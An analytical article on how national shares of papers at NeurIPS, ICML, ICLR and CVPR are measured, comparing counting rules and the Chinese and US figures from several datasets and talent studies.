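# Chinese and US shares of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR

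## How a country's share of conference papers is counted

NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR are annual conferences that publish much of the best-known work in machine learning and computer vision. They publish thousands of papers a year, and nearly every paper names the universities or companies where its authors work, which makes it possible to estimate the shares from China and the United States. Newspapers and think tanks often quote these shares when they compare the two countries. The counts treat a paper as Chinese if its authors work at an institution in China, whatever their citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American.

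A country's share depends heavily on the counting method. The same dataset of ICLR 2026 papers shows China about twelve percentage points ahead of the United States under one method and tied with it under another.

### The four conferences

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, dates from 1987, and its fact sheet calls it a multi-track interdisciplinary meeting (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, also covers machine learning as a whole. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, centres on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and its uses in areas such as machine vision, computational biology and robotics, according to BIFOLD's *ICLR 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, covers software that interprets images and video.

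Machine learning research is mostly published in conference proceedings, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a later journal article. Proceedings of Machine Learning Research published the papers from ICML 2026, held in Seoul in July, that September as *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026), and for most of them that is the final version. The usual reason is speed, because a conference has to decide by a fixed date, while a journal can take a year or more.

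Authors submit a full paper, several reviewers score it, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision to the organisers. This recommendation can go against the scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who argued successfully for papers that reviewers disliked, and highly rated papers that were rejected because an area chair spotted a serious flaw late in the process. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions that year, or 24.5%. ICLR (2026) reports that it accepted 27.4% of 19,525 submissions for its 2026 conference, counting about 5,000 withdrawn papers as rejections. Of the papers that stayed in until a decision, 39% were accepted.

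Most accepted papers are presented as posters, which their authors explain to visitors. The organisers pick a small group for talks, known as orals. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 224 orals and 5,357 accepted papers. 陈's *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (2026) reports 168 orals among 6,352 papers at ICML 2026, plus a middle tier of 536 "spotlights". The tier matters for country comparisons because at ICLR 2026 Chinese institutions led among the posters and American ones among the orals.

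### Assigning the credit

To calculate a country's share of conference papers, an analyst chooses which papers to include, reads the affiliations (the institutions that authors list), matches each institution to a country, assigns credit for each paper, and divides the country's credits by the total. Assigning credit is complicated because many papers involve institutions in more than one country. In *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, Sallan (2026) found 780 pairings of a paper with a country in a sample of 504 papers, or about 1.5 countries per paper.

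Analysts count a country's share of papers in four main ways. Whole counting gives one full credit to every institution on a paper, or to every country, and these two versions can produce quite different totals. First-author counting credits the whole paper to the first author's institution. Fractional counting splits one credit per paper equally among the institutions. Author counting treats each author as one unit.

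For any one paper, let *n* be the number of institutions on it, *m* the number of those institutions in a given country, and *a* the number of authors who work in that country. Then:

share of a country = its credits, summed over all papers ÷ all countries' credits, summed over all papers

The rules differ only in how much credit a country gets for a paper. Paper A, an invented example, has six authors: three at Tsinghua University, including the first author, one at Peking University and two at Stanford. It lists three institutions (*n* = 3), of which two are Chinese (*m* = 2), and four of its six authors are at Chinese institutions (*a* = 4). Paper B, also invented, has a single author, at Stanford.

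| Rule | Credit a country gets from one paper | Paper A: China, US | China's share, Paper A | China's share, A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, adding up institutions | *m* | 2, 1 | 67% | 50% |
| Whole, counting countries | 1 if *m* is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1, 1 | 50% | 33% |
| First-author | 1 if the first author works there, otherwise 0 | 1, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Fractional | *m* ÷ *n* | 2/3, 1/3 | 67% | 33% |
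| Author | *a* | 4, 2 | 67% | 57% |

Counting by institution gives China two credits for Paper A, one for Tsinghua and one for Peking University. Counting by country gives China one credit. Under first-author counting, the result depends only on the order of the names, so China would get no credit if a Stanford author were listed first.

For Paper A alone, three of the rules give the same share, 67%, but they give different shares once Paper B is included. Under fractional counting, Paper B's only author earns the United States a full credit, as much as the three institutions on Paper A share. Fractional counting therefore lowers the share of any country whose papers tend to list many institutions. Author counting favours countries with large teams, while adding up institutions favours countries whose universities and companies write papers together.

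The right rule depends on the question. To find the share of papers with any Chinese involvement, each paper is counted once for every country involved, and each country's count is divided by the total number of papers. The percentages will then add up to more than 100, because Paper A, for example, counts as 100% Chinese and 100% American. Dividing up the programme without counting any paper twice requires fractional or first-author counting.

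Institution credits can be mistaken for papers. SuanNi, in *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026*, wrote that Chinese institutions contributed 5,000 papers to ICLR 2026 and American ones 3,785. SuanNi's worldwide figures add up to 12,571, but the conference accepted only 5,357 papers, so the figures must be institution credits, at a little over two per paper. China's 5,000 is 40% of those credits. If it were a count of papers, 93% of accepted papers would have a Chinese institution.

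The total number of accepted papers also grows from year to year. ICLR accepted 3,704 papers in 2025 and 5,357 in 2026. If a country had 1,000 papers in each year, counted fractionally, its share would have fallen from 27% to 19%. A paper accepted from one country doesn't necessarily take a place from another country's paper. The NeurIPS chairs say that space played a negligible role in their 2025 decisions and that they accepted comfortably fewer main-track papers than the venue could hold.

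### One dataset, two results

The best-known recent example comes from Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a Ukrainian computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital. He collected the PDFs of the more than 5,000 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, extracted the affiliations and put the dataset on GitHub. A chart of the results went viral. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, mainland China accounted for about 44% among the top 50 institutions and the United States for about 32%, with Hong Kong at 7.7% and Europe below 10%. These shares are based on the sum of each institution's whole count. Under fractional counting of the full dataset, mainland China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

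The difference almost certainly comes from a change in the denominator as well as in the counting rule. The 44% is a share among fifty institutions, whereas the newspaper gives the 28.1% as a share "of the total". A list of the top 50 leaves out the many smaller institutions, and with them a good deal of the rest of the world. China and the United States together hold 76% in the chart and 56.4% in the fractional count, so the share of all other countries rises from 24% to 43.6%. For split credit alone to cause this rise, institutions in those countries would have to earn, on average, about 2.4 times as much credit per paper as Chinese and American ones. That is hard to believe, because they would have to publish largely alone while Chinese and American institutions published in large collaborations.

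AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) offers a rough check on how much the cut-off at 50 explains. AI World, a project that maps AI research and companies, also read the affiliations printed in the ICLR 2026 papers. It found that Chinese institutions made up about 40% of the affiliations on posters and American ones about 30%. SuanNi's 12,571 credits appear to come from this count, and such a large total suggests that the count extends well beyond the top 50. The two datasets also agree closely where they overlap. Lopushanskyy has 332 papers for Tsinghua under whole counting, and SuanNi has 331. On this evidence, widening the denominator lowers the Chinese share by about four points and the American share by about two. The American share is then within two points of its fractional figure of 28.3%, but the Chinese share is still about twelve points above its 28.1%.

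Splitting the credit must account for some of what remains, and affiliations that Lopushanskyy could not place probably account for some too. Sallan, who studied ICLR 2025 in response to this work, points out that authors often give an address with no country, such as "Department of Computer Science", so many entries in the dataset are labeled "Other". If the total includes these entries, then 28.1% and 28.3% are both too low.

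China leads the United States by about 1.4 to 1 in the chart and about 1.3 to 1 in AI World's count, so the cut-off hardly affects the ratio. China's lead disappears in the fractional count, most likely because papers with Chinese authors list more institutions, as Paper A does, so each institution gets a smaller share. The order of the two countries in that count means little, because the gap of 0.2 points amounts to about eleven papers, and a modest imbalance between Chinese and American entries under "Other" would be enough to reverse it.

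Lopushanskyy also ranked institutions by first author. Tsinghua still ranked first, but its count fell from 332 papers to 174. The other 158, nearly half, had first authors from other institutions.

### Reading the affiliations

Lopushanskyy worked from the PDFs. An easier source is OpenReview, the website on which most of these conferences run their peer review, where authors keep a profile that lists their employer. But an analyst who reads the profile months later will see the author's current employer, which may not be the one the author had when writing the paper. If a student wrote a paper at Tsinghua and has since joined Google, the credit goes to the United States. This error can favor either country, and it grows the longer the analyst waits.

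*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) used OpenReview to count the distinct active affiliations on each NeurIPS 2025 paper, so one author with a university post and a company job could add two affiliations to the count. AI World, which published that analysis, switched to the affiliations printed on the papers for ICLR 2026 and called the new method more robust, which it probably is. Differences between AI World's two sets of figures may therefore come from the change in method rather than a change in who writes the papers.

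Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, which draws on OpenReview, lists 11,395 for China and 5,251 for the United States without naming the unit. The figures might count authors or submissions, including rejected ones, but they cannot count accepted papers, because Paper Copilot lists only 5,343 of those. Without the unit, the ratio of more than two to one between the countries cannot be compared with any of the percentages above.

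Company papers are also hard to assign to a country because many companies have laboratories abroad. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* mentions Microsoft's research facilities in Beijing and the offices of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in San Jose and Seattle. A Microsoft paper from Beijing is American if an analyst goes by the company's headquarters, but Chinese if the analyst goes by the laboratory's address. By SuanNi's figures, companies supplied about a quarter of China's credits at ICLR 2026, so the choice could plausibly change a country's share by a percentage point or more.

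Analysts cannot match some affiliations to a country, so they have to decide whether to keep these in the total. Suppose that out of 100 credits, 36 are Chinese, 27 are American and 10 are unknown. China's share is 36% and the US share is 27% if the total includes the unknowns, but they rise to 40% and 30% if it excludes them.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China, but its universities have their own funding system, and many datasets code it as a separate territory. The choice matters because several of those universities publish many papers. In the ICLR 2026 chart, adding Hong Kong's 7.7% raises China's share from about 44% to nearly 52%. That total is a share of the whole-count credits among the top 50 institutions, so it doesn't support the conclusion some social media users drew, that China had produced more than half of all the papers at the conference.

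An analyst can add the mainland China and Hong Kong figures when credits are divided among institutions, because each institution's credits belong to one or the other, but not when credits are divided among countries. For example, one paper in Sallan's sample has authors in mainland China, Hong Kong and the United States. If Hong Kong is counted separately, each of the three gets a third of the credits, and adding the first two gives China two thirds. But if Hong Kong is counted as part of China, the paper has only two countries and China should get half. To merge the figures correctly, the analyst has to go back to the papers and recount the countries on each one.

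Some sources count Hong Kong under China without saying so. Paper Copilot's list of the top eight countries ends with Canada at 349 and has no entry for Hong Kong. Yet its list of institutions gives the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology 482 and the Chinese University of Hong Kong 387. If both lists use the same unit, either university alone would have put Hong Kong ahead of Canada, so Paper Copilot very probably counted both under China.

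### Which papers to include

Sources differ on the number of papers at NeurIPS 2025. The organisers and Nikkei Asia give 5,290 accepted papers. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of where the conference's authors trained and work, gives 5,823.

The smaller figure covers only the main track. NeurIPS also has a track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), and in 2025 it added one for position papers, which argue for a point of view. NeurIPS (2025) reports 40 accepted position papers, which leaves 493 papers of the gap between the two figures. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 1,995 submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track. If that track accepted the 493 papers, its acceptance rate was 24.7%, close to the 25.3% of a year earlier.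 So 5,823 is almost certainly the total for all three tracks.

Including the two smaller tracks affects national shares less than the other counting choices do. These tracks make up about 9% of the combined total, so even if China's share in them differed by 20 points from its share in the main track, including them would change its overall share by less than two points.

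## The shares at each conference

In 2025 China had a modest lead over the United States at NeurIPS and a very large one at CVPR, while the United States was slightly ahead at ICML. At ICLR, which country led depends on how papers are counted. Several analysts produced these results using different counting rules, so only some of them can be compared directly.

### NeurIPS

In 2020, 65% of NeurIPS papers had an author at an American institution, and 13.6% came from Chinese institutions. In 2025 China led for the first time. The Economist, in *China is winning the AI talent race* (March 2026), counted papers by first author and found 2,152 from China (about 37%) and 1,810 from the United States (about 32%). These percentages imply a total of roughly 5,700 papers, so The Economist evidently included the smaller tracks as well as the 5,290 papers of the main track.

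China's share rose by at least 23 points from 2020 to 2025, whether the 13.6% for 2020 counts first authors or any author. Every paper with a first author in China also counts as having a Chinese author, so the share with any Chinese author was at least 37% in 2025. The American fall is harder to measure. The 65% includes papers with an American co-author but a first author elsewhere, and the 32% excludes them, so some of the apparent halving comes from the change in counting rule.

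First-author counting is a fairly demanding test of China's lead because it gives only one credit per paper. At ICLR 2026, China led by about twelve points when every institution earned full credit, but the lead disappeared under fractional counting. At NeurIPS 2025, China led even with one credit per paper. It also came first under other counting rules. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, analysed all accepted papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that China had overtaken every other region and was growing fastest. They list Hong Kong among the research hubs outside China, so their result doesn't seem to depend on counting it as part of China. The Carnegie study, which counts authors, found that 40.6% worked in China and 34.2% in the United States, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

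Whether The Economist counted Hong Kong with China could still affect its figures considerably. In the ICLR 2026 chart, Hong Kong had about 15% of the combined credits of mainland China and Hong Kong. If the 2,152 papers include Hong Kong's in that proportion, the mainland led about 1,830 of them, barely more than the American 1,810. If they exclude Hong Kong's, adding them would raise the Chinese figure to about 2,530. The 15% is probably somewhat high, since the chart covers only the top 50 institutions and Hong Kong's research is concentrated in a few large universities.

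WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* cites a different figure from The Economist, that roughly half of the NeurIPS 2025 papers came from researchers with a Chinese academic background. This figure is easy to confuse with the 37%, but it is based on where the researchers studied, and many of them now work in the United States.

Rankings of institutions fit the trend, but they are weaker evidence about countries, because a country can do well in them by having a few very large universities. Eight of the top 20 institutions by accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 were Chinese universities, Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post. In AI World's data for 2025, cited by Nikkei Asia, Tsinghua came first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

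### Papers with authors in both countries

The counting rule matters more when more papers have authors in both China and the United States. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found 141 such papers among the 5,290 at NeurIPS 2025 (2.7%) and 134 among the 4,497 at NeurIPS 2024 (3.0%). The reporter, Will Knight, had OpenAI's coding model, Codex, write a script that searched each paper's author field for American and Chinese institutions, then checked as many of the results as possible by hand.

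If WIRED's count of 141 joint papers is right, whole counting by country adds about three percentage points to the two shares combined. It doesn't change the gap between them, because each joint paper adds one paper to each country's total. First-author counting can change the gap, because it credits each joint paper to only one country. If all 141 had Chinese first authors, splitting each equally between the two countries would cut China's lead in The Economist's count from 342 papers to about 200. Erasing the lead would take at least 342 joint papers, more than twice WIRED's number, all with Chinese first authors.

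WIRED's count of 141 joint papers is probably too low and is best read as a minimum. The script had to recognise an institution in each country, so if it recognised 80% of the papers from each, it would find only about 64% of the joint ones. Sallan's ICLR 2025 sample also suggests an undercount. It has about 1.5 countries per paper, so at least a quarter of the papers were international, unless those papers averaged more than three countries each. If only 3% of papers joined China and the United States, these would make up at most about a tenth of international papers. That seems low for the two largest producers, even allowing for the many papers that pair mainland China with Hong Kong.

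Even if that number were a few times higher, most Chinese papers would have no American co-author. This helps to explain the ICLR 2026 results, where China led only when each institution received full credit. The additional institutions on Chinese papers must mostly be in China, Hong Kong or third countries.

### Author counts at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR

Paper Copilot comes closest to applying one rule to several conferences. Its *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 for China and 9,058 for the United States. These figures seem to count authors once for each paper, so a person with three papers counts three times. The dataset has only 5,526 papers, but the eight countries on the list add up to 26,167, or 4.7 per paper, which is about what author counting would give. Tsinghua's total supports this reading. It has 859 entries, whereas WIRED gives it 390 papers, so each Tsinghua paper would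 average 2.2 Tsinghua authors.

The equivalent pages for ICML 2025, CVPR 2024 and CVPR 2025 show between 4.2 and 4.8 entries per paper, so they very probably use the same unit. The shares below are calculated from the eight largest countries' entries only, so they are higher than shares of all entries would be.

| Conference | China, entries | US, entries | China, share | US, share | Chinese entries per American one |
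|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 12,046 | 9,058 | 46% | 35% | 1.33 |
| ICML 2025 | 5,521 | 5,920 | 38% | 41% | 0.93 |
| CVPR 2024 | 7,145 | 3,271 | 55% | 25% | 2.18 |
| CVPR 2025 | 8,192 | 2,966 | 60% | 22% | 2.76 |

The NeurIPS and ICML datasets contain some rejected papers, 251 and 162 of them, but these make up less than 5% of each.

The Chinese figures almost certainly include Hong Kong, as they do in Paper Copilot's ICLR 2026 data. Hong Kong has no row of its own at CVPR 2025, although the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology alone has 198 entries and Canada, the last country listed, has only 234. At NeurIPS, the Chinese University of Hong Kong has 439 entries and Australia, the last country listed, has 455.

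Excluding Hong Kong would not change the order at any of the three conferences. If Hong Kong supplied 15% of the Chinese entries, as in the ICLR chart, the mainland would still lead at NeurIPS, by about 10,250 to 9,058, and the American lead at ICML would grow. At CVPR 2025, the eighth and last institution on the list has 196 entries, so no unlisted Hong Kong institution can have more than that. Even ten institutions with as many entries as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology would have fewer than 2,000 in total, and the mainland would still have more than twice the American total.

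At NeurIPS 2025, China leads the United States by 1.33 to 1 in a count of authors and by 1.19 to 1 in a count of first authors. The difference of about 12% gives some idea of how much author counting raises China's lead, though part of it may come from Hong Kong. The same correction would leave China ahead by about 2.5 to 1 at CVPR 2025 and the United States ahead by about 1.2 to 1 at ICML. The correction is crude, since team sizes may differ between fields, but it would have to be several times larger to erase China's lead at CVPR.

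American institutions were also more prominent at ICML 2025 than at NeurIPS later that year. Google had the most entries at ICML, 543, ahead of Tsinghua with 473, and Stanford, Berkeley and Meta were all in the top eight. At NeurIPS, Google was the only American institution in the top eight.

### ICLR

The ICLR figures are the most disputed of the four conferences, and there is no usable series. For 2025, Sallan counted each paper once for every country on it, with Hong Kong separate, and found the United States first and China second, followed at some distance by the United Kingdom and Canada. The sample includes only papers that Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications, had indexed. These were about one in seven of the accepted papers and weren't a random sample, so a small American lead might not hold across all accepted papers, though a large one probably would.

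Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* lists 18,906 entries for China and 18,875 for the United States. The eight countries listed have about 47,000 entries in total. That is nearly 13 per accepted paper but only about four for each of the 11,672 submissions, so the page evidently includes rejected and withdrawn papers. Its figures therefore describe submissions to ICLR and can't be compared with those for accepted papers at the other conferences.

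For ICLR 2026, Paper Copilot has more than two Chinese entries for every American one. Each entry here seems to be one author on one accepted paper. Tsinghua has 702 entries, and Lopushanskyy found 332 Tsinghua papers, which gives 2.1 entries per paper, almost the same as at NeurIPS. But the ratio of Chinese to American entries is doubtful, because China and Hong Kong together have only about 1.6 times as many credits as the US in Lopushanskyy's chart, which already uses a rule that favours China.

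Missing American affiliations are a likely cause. Google was second among institutions in the ICLR 2025 data, with 1,384 entries, but was not in the top eight in 2026. The 2026 data have only 3.7 entries per accepted paper, fewer than at the other conferences. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* warns that missing or ambiguous affiliations may appear as blank or unmapped countries. If American authors are missing more often than Chinese ones, the ratio is too high.

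China probably gained ground at ICLR between 2025 and 2026. The United States led in Sallan's sample for 2025, and the two countries were level in 2026 under the counting rule least favourable to China. The size of the gain is unknown because no two of these counts use both the same rule and the same population of papers.

### CVPR

China's lead is largest at CVPR, the only one of the four conferences with two comparable years. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of accepted papers rose by 6%, from 2,719 to 2,878, while Chinese author entries rose by 15% and American entries fell by 9%. The ratio of Chinese to American entries in 2025 was 2.8 to 1. It would have been 2.5 to 1 if American entries had stayed at their 2024 level of 3,271.

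In the organisers' opening slides for CVPR 2026, China came first in the number of authors and reviewers, and the United States came first in area chairs. The slides give a total of 44,011 authors, which is too many for the accepted papers alone. *The Map of CVPR 2026*, an analysis of the 5,010 papers in that year's programme, found 20,671 distinct authors. The average paper had 6.3 authors, so counting people once for each paper they wrote would still give only about 31,600. The slides must therefore count everyone who submitted a paper, which means China's lead in authors is for submitted papers.

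The American lead in area chairs is compatible with this. Area chairs are senior researchers, so where they work probably reflects who was prominent in computer vision some years ago. Most people who wrote the 2026 submissions are earlier in their careers.

### Why China is strongest in computer vision

The evidence on this question is circumstantial. One explanation is that China started early, largely because of an American company. Microsoft's research lab in Beijing produced ResNet, a design whose shortcut connections between layers made much deeper neural networks practical to train. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), the journal Nature found the ResNet paper to be the most cited research of this century. Kaiming He, who co-wrote it, studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind.

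In an opinion piece, the Stanford Review, a student publication, adds the Swin Transformer of 2021, another influential vision model from Microsoft's Chinese laboratory. It argues that Chinese universities then mostly adapted American ideas, and that this has since changed. At NeurIPS 2024, a team from Peking University and ByteDance won a best paper award for a new way of generating images. A handful of famous papers can't account for thousands of author entries, but they do show that Beijing had one of the world's leading vision groups about a decade ago. A group like that trains students and gives local universities research to build on, though nobody seems to have measured how much of today's output can be traced to it.

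American companies may also have turned to other subjects or stopped publishing. Google had 360 entries at CVPR 2024, second only to Tsinghua. In 2025 it was no longer among the top eight institutions, so it had at most 196, a fall of at least 164. The American total fell by 305, so if most of the Google authors worked in the United States, Google would account for more than half of the American decline. Some of Google's fall may be due to labelling, since its researchers also sign papers as Google DeepMind. Meta's entries rose from 228 to 275, so the decline was not general among American companies.

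Commercial demand is another possible explanation for China's lead at CVPR. CVPR (2026) lists autonomous vehicles and robotics as subjects, and China has large industries in electric cars, cameras and robots. But if companies were driving the lead directly, more of them should appear near the top of the list. Tencent is the only Chinese company in the top eight at CVPR 2025. It ranks eighth with 196 entries, compared with 412 for Peking University and 383 for Zhejiang University. Companies may still influence what universities study by funding projects and hiring graduates, but the author counts don't measure that.

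### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

All of these shares depend on Chinese researchers choosing to submit to conferences that are mostly run from abroad. That choice became a political issue in the spring of 2026, when NeurIPS introduced a rule restricting the participation of institutions under US sanctions. NeurIPS reversed the rule after Chinese researchers and scientific bodies objected.

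Discussion in China continued after the reversal. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that national scientific bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making the conferences more competitive. One of the bodies was the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an umbrella organisation for the country's scientific societies. The source for this was a scientist involved in one of the conferences, who was not authorised to speak to the press. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, called for a more equal system of academic evaluation in a post on the social network Xiaohongshu. "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others," Wu wrote.

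A move to domestic conferences would lower China's share at NeurIPS even if Chinese research stayed the same. In The Economist's count, China had 342 more papers than the US, which is about 16% of the papers led from China. If one in six of those papers had appeared elsewhere, the two countries would have been about level.

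## What the AI Index and the talent studies measure

Articles about China's share of papers at these conferences often cite Stanford's AI Index or a series of talent studies that the think tank MacroPolo began and Carnegie China continued. The AI Index counts AI papers from all journals and conferences, and the talent studies count the people who write NeurIPS papers. Neither source gives a country's share of the papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or CVPR.

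### The AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026* is the latest edition of an annual statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its publications section uses software to identify AI papers among the English-language papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. It counts about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, some 62,000 of them from conferences. NeurIPS and CVPR together accepted about 7,200 papers that year, less than 3% of the 258,000. For the four conferences, the report gives attendance (26,380 people at NeurIPS in 2025, for example) but no figures by country.

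China had 17.8% of the 2024 publications and the United States had 7.3%, slightly less than India. The report uses whole counting, which credits a paper in full to each country represented among its authors. The published shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all these credits, not of all the papers.

The largest category is "unknown", at 39.3%. OpenAlex has no usable institution for these papers' authors, often because the paper omits it or gives it in an irregular form. Leaving out the unknowns raises China's share to 29.2% and the American share to 12.0%. The ratio stays at 2.4 to 1 only because this calculation assumes that the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest.

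China would probably still lead if the missing countries were filled in. The United States would need at least 27% of the unknown counts to match China, even if China had none of them. The size of the lead is much less certain, because the ratio would drop to 1.7 to 1 if the two countries each had a fifth of the unknown counts.

Papers with no known country also make it risky to compare years. In 2024 the American share fell by three percentage points, from about 10%, while the unknown share jumped. Stanford HAI thinks the jump probably reflects changes in the database's coverage, so some of the American decline may be due to American papers being counted as unknown.

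China received 20.6% of citations, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%. Relative to their shares of publications, the United States received about one and a half times as many citations as China, assuming that the unknowns are treated the same way in both sets of shares.

The South China Morning Post reasonably cited the AI Index's totals as background to its story on ICLR 2026, but a country can lead in AI papers overall for years without leading at the most selective conferences. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), which used a different database, already put China ahead of the United States in total AI conference papers in 2019, but China didn't take the lead at NeurIPS until 2025. In 2020, American papers still received 40.1% of citations to AI conference papers, compared with 11.8% for Chinese papers.

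That edition's list of main takeaways says that the United States had more AI conference papers than China throughout the previous decade. The takeaway probably omits the word "cited" by mistake, because elsewhere the report says "more cited" conference papers, which fits its data.

The 2026 edition also says that the United States has more AI talent than any other country. That claim uses data from Zeki, which identifies talent only outside China, so it doesn't show whether the United States has more than China. Definitions of an AI researcher also vary widely. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, whereas Digital Science, a research data company, counts 14,000 active AI researchers there and 51,000 in China, according to 凤凰网.

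### MacroPolo's talent tracker

MacroPolo belonged to the Paulson Institute, an American organisation that studies relations with China. Its researchers sampled NeurIPS authors and looked up where each had taken an undergraduate degree, attended graduate school and gone to work. They used the country of the undergraduate degree as a stand-in for country of origin.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) mentions Yang Zhilin, who earned a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. A talent study always records Yang's country of origin as China, but changes the country of work from the United States to China.

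The undergraduate degree is an imperfect guide to where someone comes from. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American. Workplaces can also be hard to assign to a country. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the tracker, assigned companies to the country of their headquarters and counted Hong Kong institutions as Chinese. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) uses headquarters for some figures and the researcher's own location for others.

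The first edition of the tracker used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. China was the largest source of researchers, with 29% of first degrees, compared with 20% for the United States. However, 59% of the authors worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones. With a sample of this size, the 59% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Among the authors with a Chinese first degree, 56% were in the United States and 34% in China.

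MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that the Chinese share of first degrees had risen to 47% by NeurIPS 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the American share as 18%. The United States was still the most common place to work, with 42% of authors against China's 28%, according to figures quoted by Sheehan and Zhuang. Sheehan co-wrote the original tracker.

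MacroPolo described NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. The figure comes from the conference's paper acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019, rather than from a ranking of researchers. The group leaves out many good researchers who don't submit to NeurIPS in a given year and includes many students with a single paper.

### Carnegie China's update

MacroPolo closed in 2025. In September 2026, Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a new edition by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors, and the study covers the 10,280 whose full careers, from first degree to current employer, Ma and Yang could trace. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories came from OpenReview profiles and that AI coding tools processed them, with human checks.

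The new edition puts 41% of the authors in China and 34% in the United States. Its 2022 figures are 27% and 46%, slightly different from those Sheehan and Zhuang quote.

| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo's figures | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022, Carnegie China's baseline | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

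The two versions of the 2022 figures come from the same study, so sampling error can't explain the difference unless someone drew a new sample. Dropping authors with no known workplace can't explain it either, because that would have raised both countries' shares, and China's is lower in the newer version. A different treatment of companies' foreign laboratories could explain it, though this is a guess. If Google's researchers in London and Microsoft's in Beijing were counted as American, the US share would rise, with most of the gain coming from third countries, and China's would fall slightly.

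On either baseline, China gained about 13 points between 2022 and 2025 and moved from well behind the United States to clearly ahead. The American decline is 12 points on Carnegie China's baseline but only 8 on MacroPolo's, so a figure for the decline is ambiguous unless the baseline is named.

The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States almost certainly grew between 2022 and 2025, even though their share fell, and the number working in China grew much faster. If the 2025 sample is representative, about 8,800 authors worked in the United States that year. The conference accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, so for the US number to have been that high then, there would have to have been about seven different authors per paper across all countries, compared with 4.4 in 2025.

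Most of China's gain seems to come from researchers who never left. The share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Returning émigrés seem to account for less of the gain. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 Chinese-trained researchers in the 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

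The sample is the weakest part of the 2025 study. Earlier editions drew authors at random, but this one includes only people with complete histories, and authors from some countries may be more likely to fill in their profiles. The Economist's work on the same conference provides a partial check.

### The Economist's sample

The Economist looked at 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that 51% of their authors had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% in 2019. Nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities were Chinese, 凤凰网 reports. Tsinghua had trained 4% of the authors, and MIT, the leading American university, had trained 1%.

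The 51% is six points below Carnegie China's 57%, and chance is unlikely to account for all of that gap. Co-authors often come from the same country, so a sample of papers is less informative than its number of authors suggests. But even if the co-authors of each paper had all studied in the same country, the margin of error would be only about four points.

The gap is similar among authors who work in the United States. In The Economist's sample, about 35% of them had a first degree from China. The Paulson Institute's figure for 2022, cited by Nikkei Asia, was 38%, and Carnegie China reports a rise of four points since then, which implies about 42%. Both gaps are in the same direction, so Chinese-trained researchers may well be over-represented among people with complete OpenReview histories. The Economist may also have kept authors it couldn't trace in its total, which would lower both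 of its percentages. Whichever explanation is right, between half and three-fifths of NeurIPS authors took their first degree in China.

The studies' figures are closer for the share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China. Carnegie China puts it at 69%. The Economist puts it at nearly 70%, more than double the 2019 share, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

### Where researchers studied and where they work

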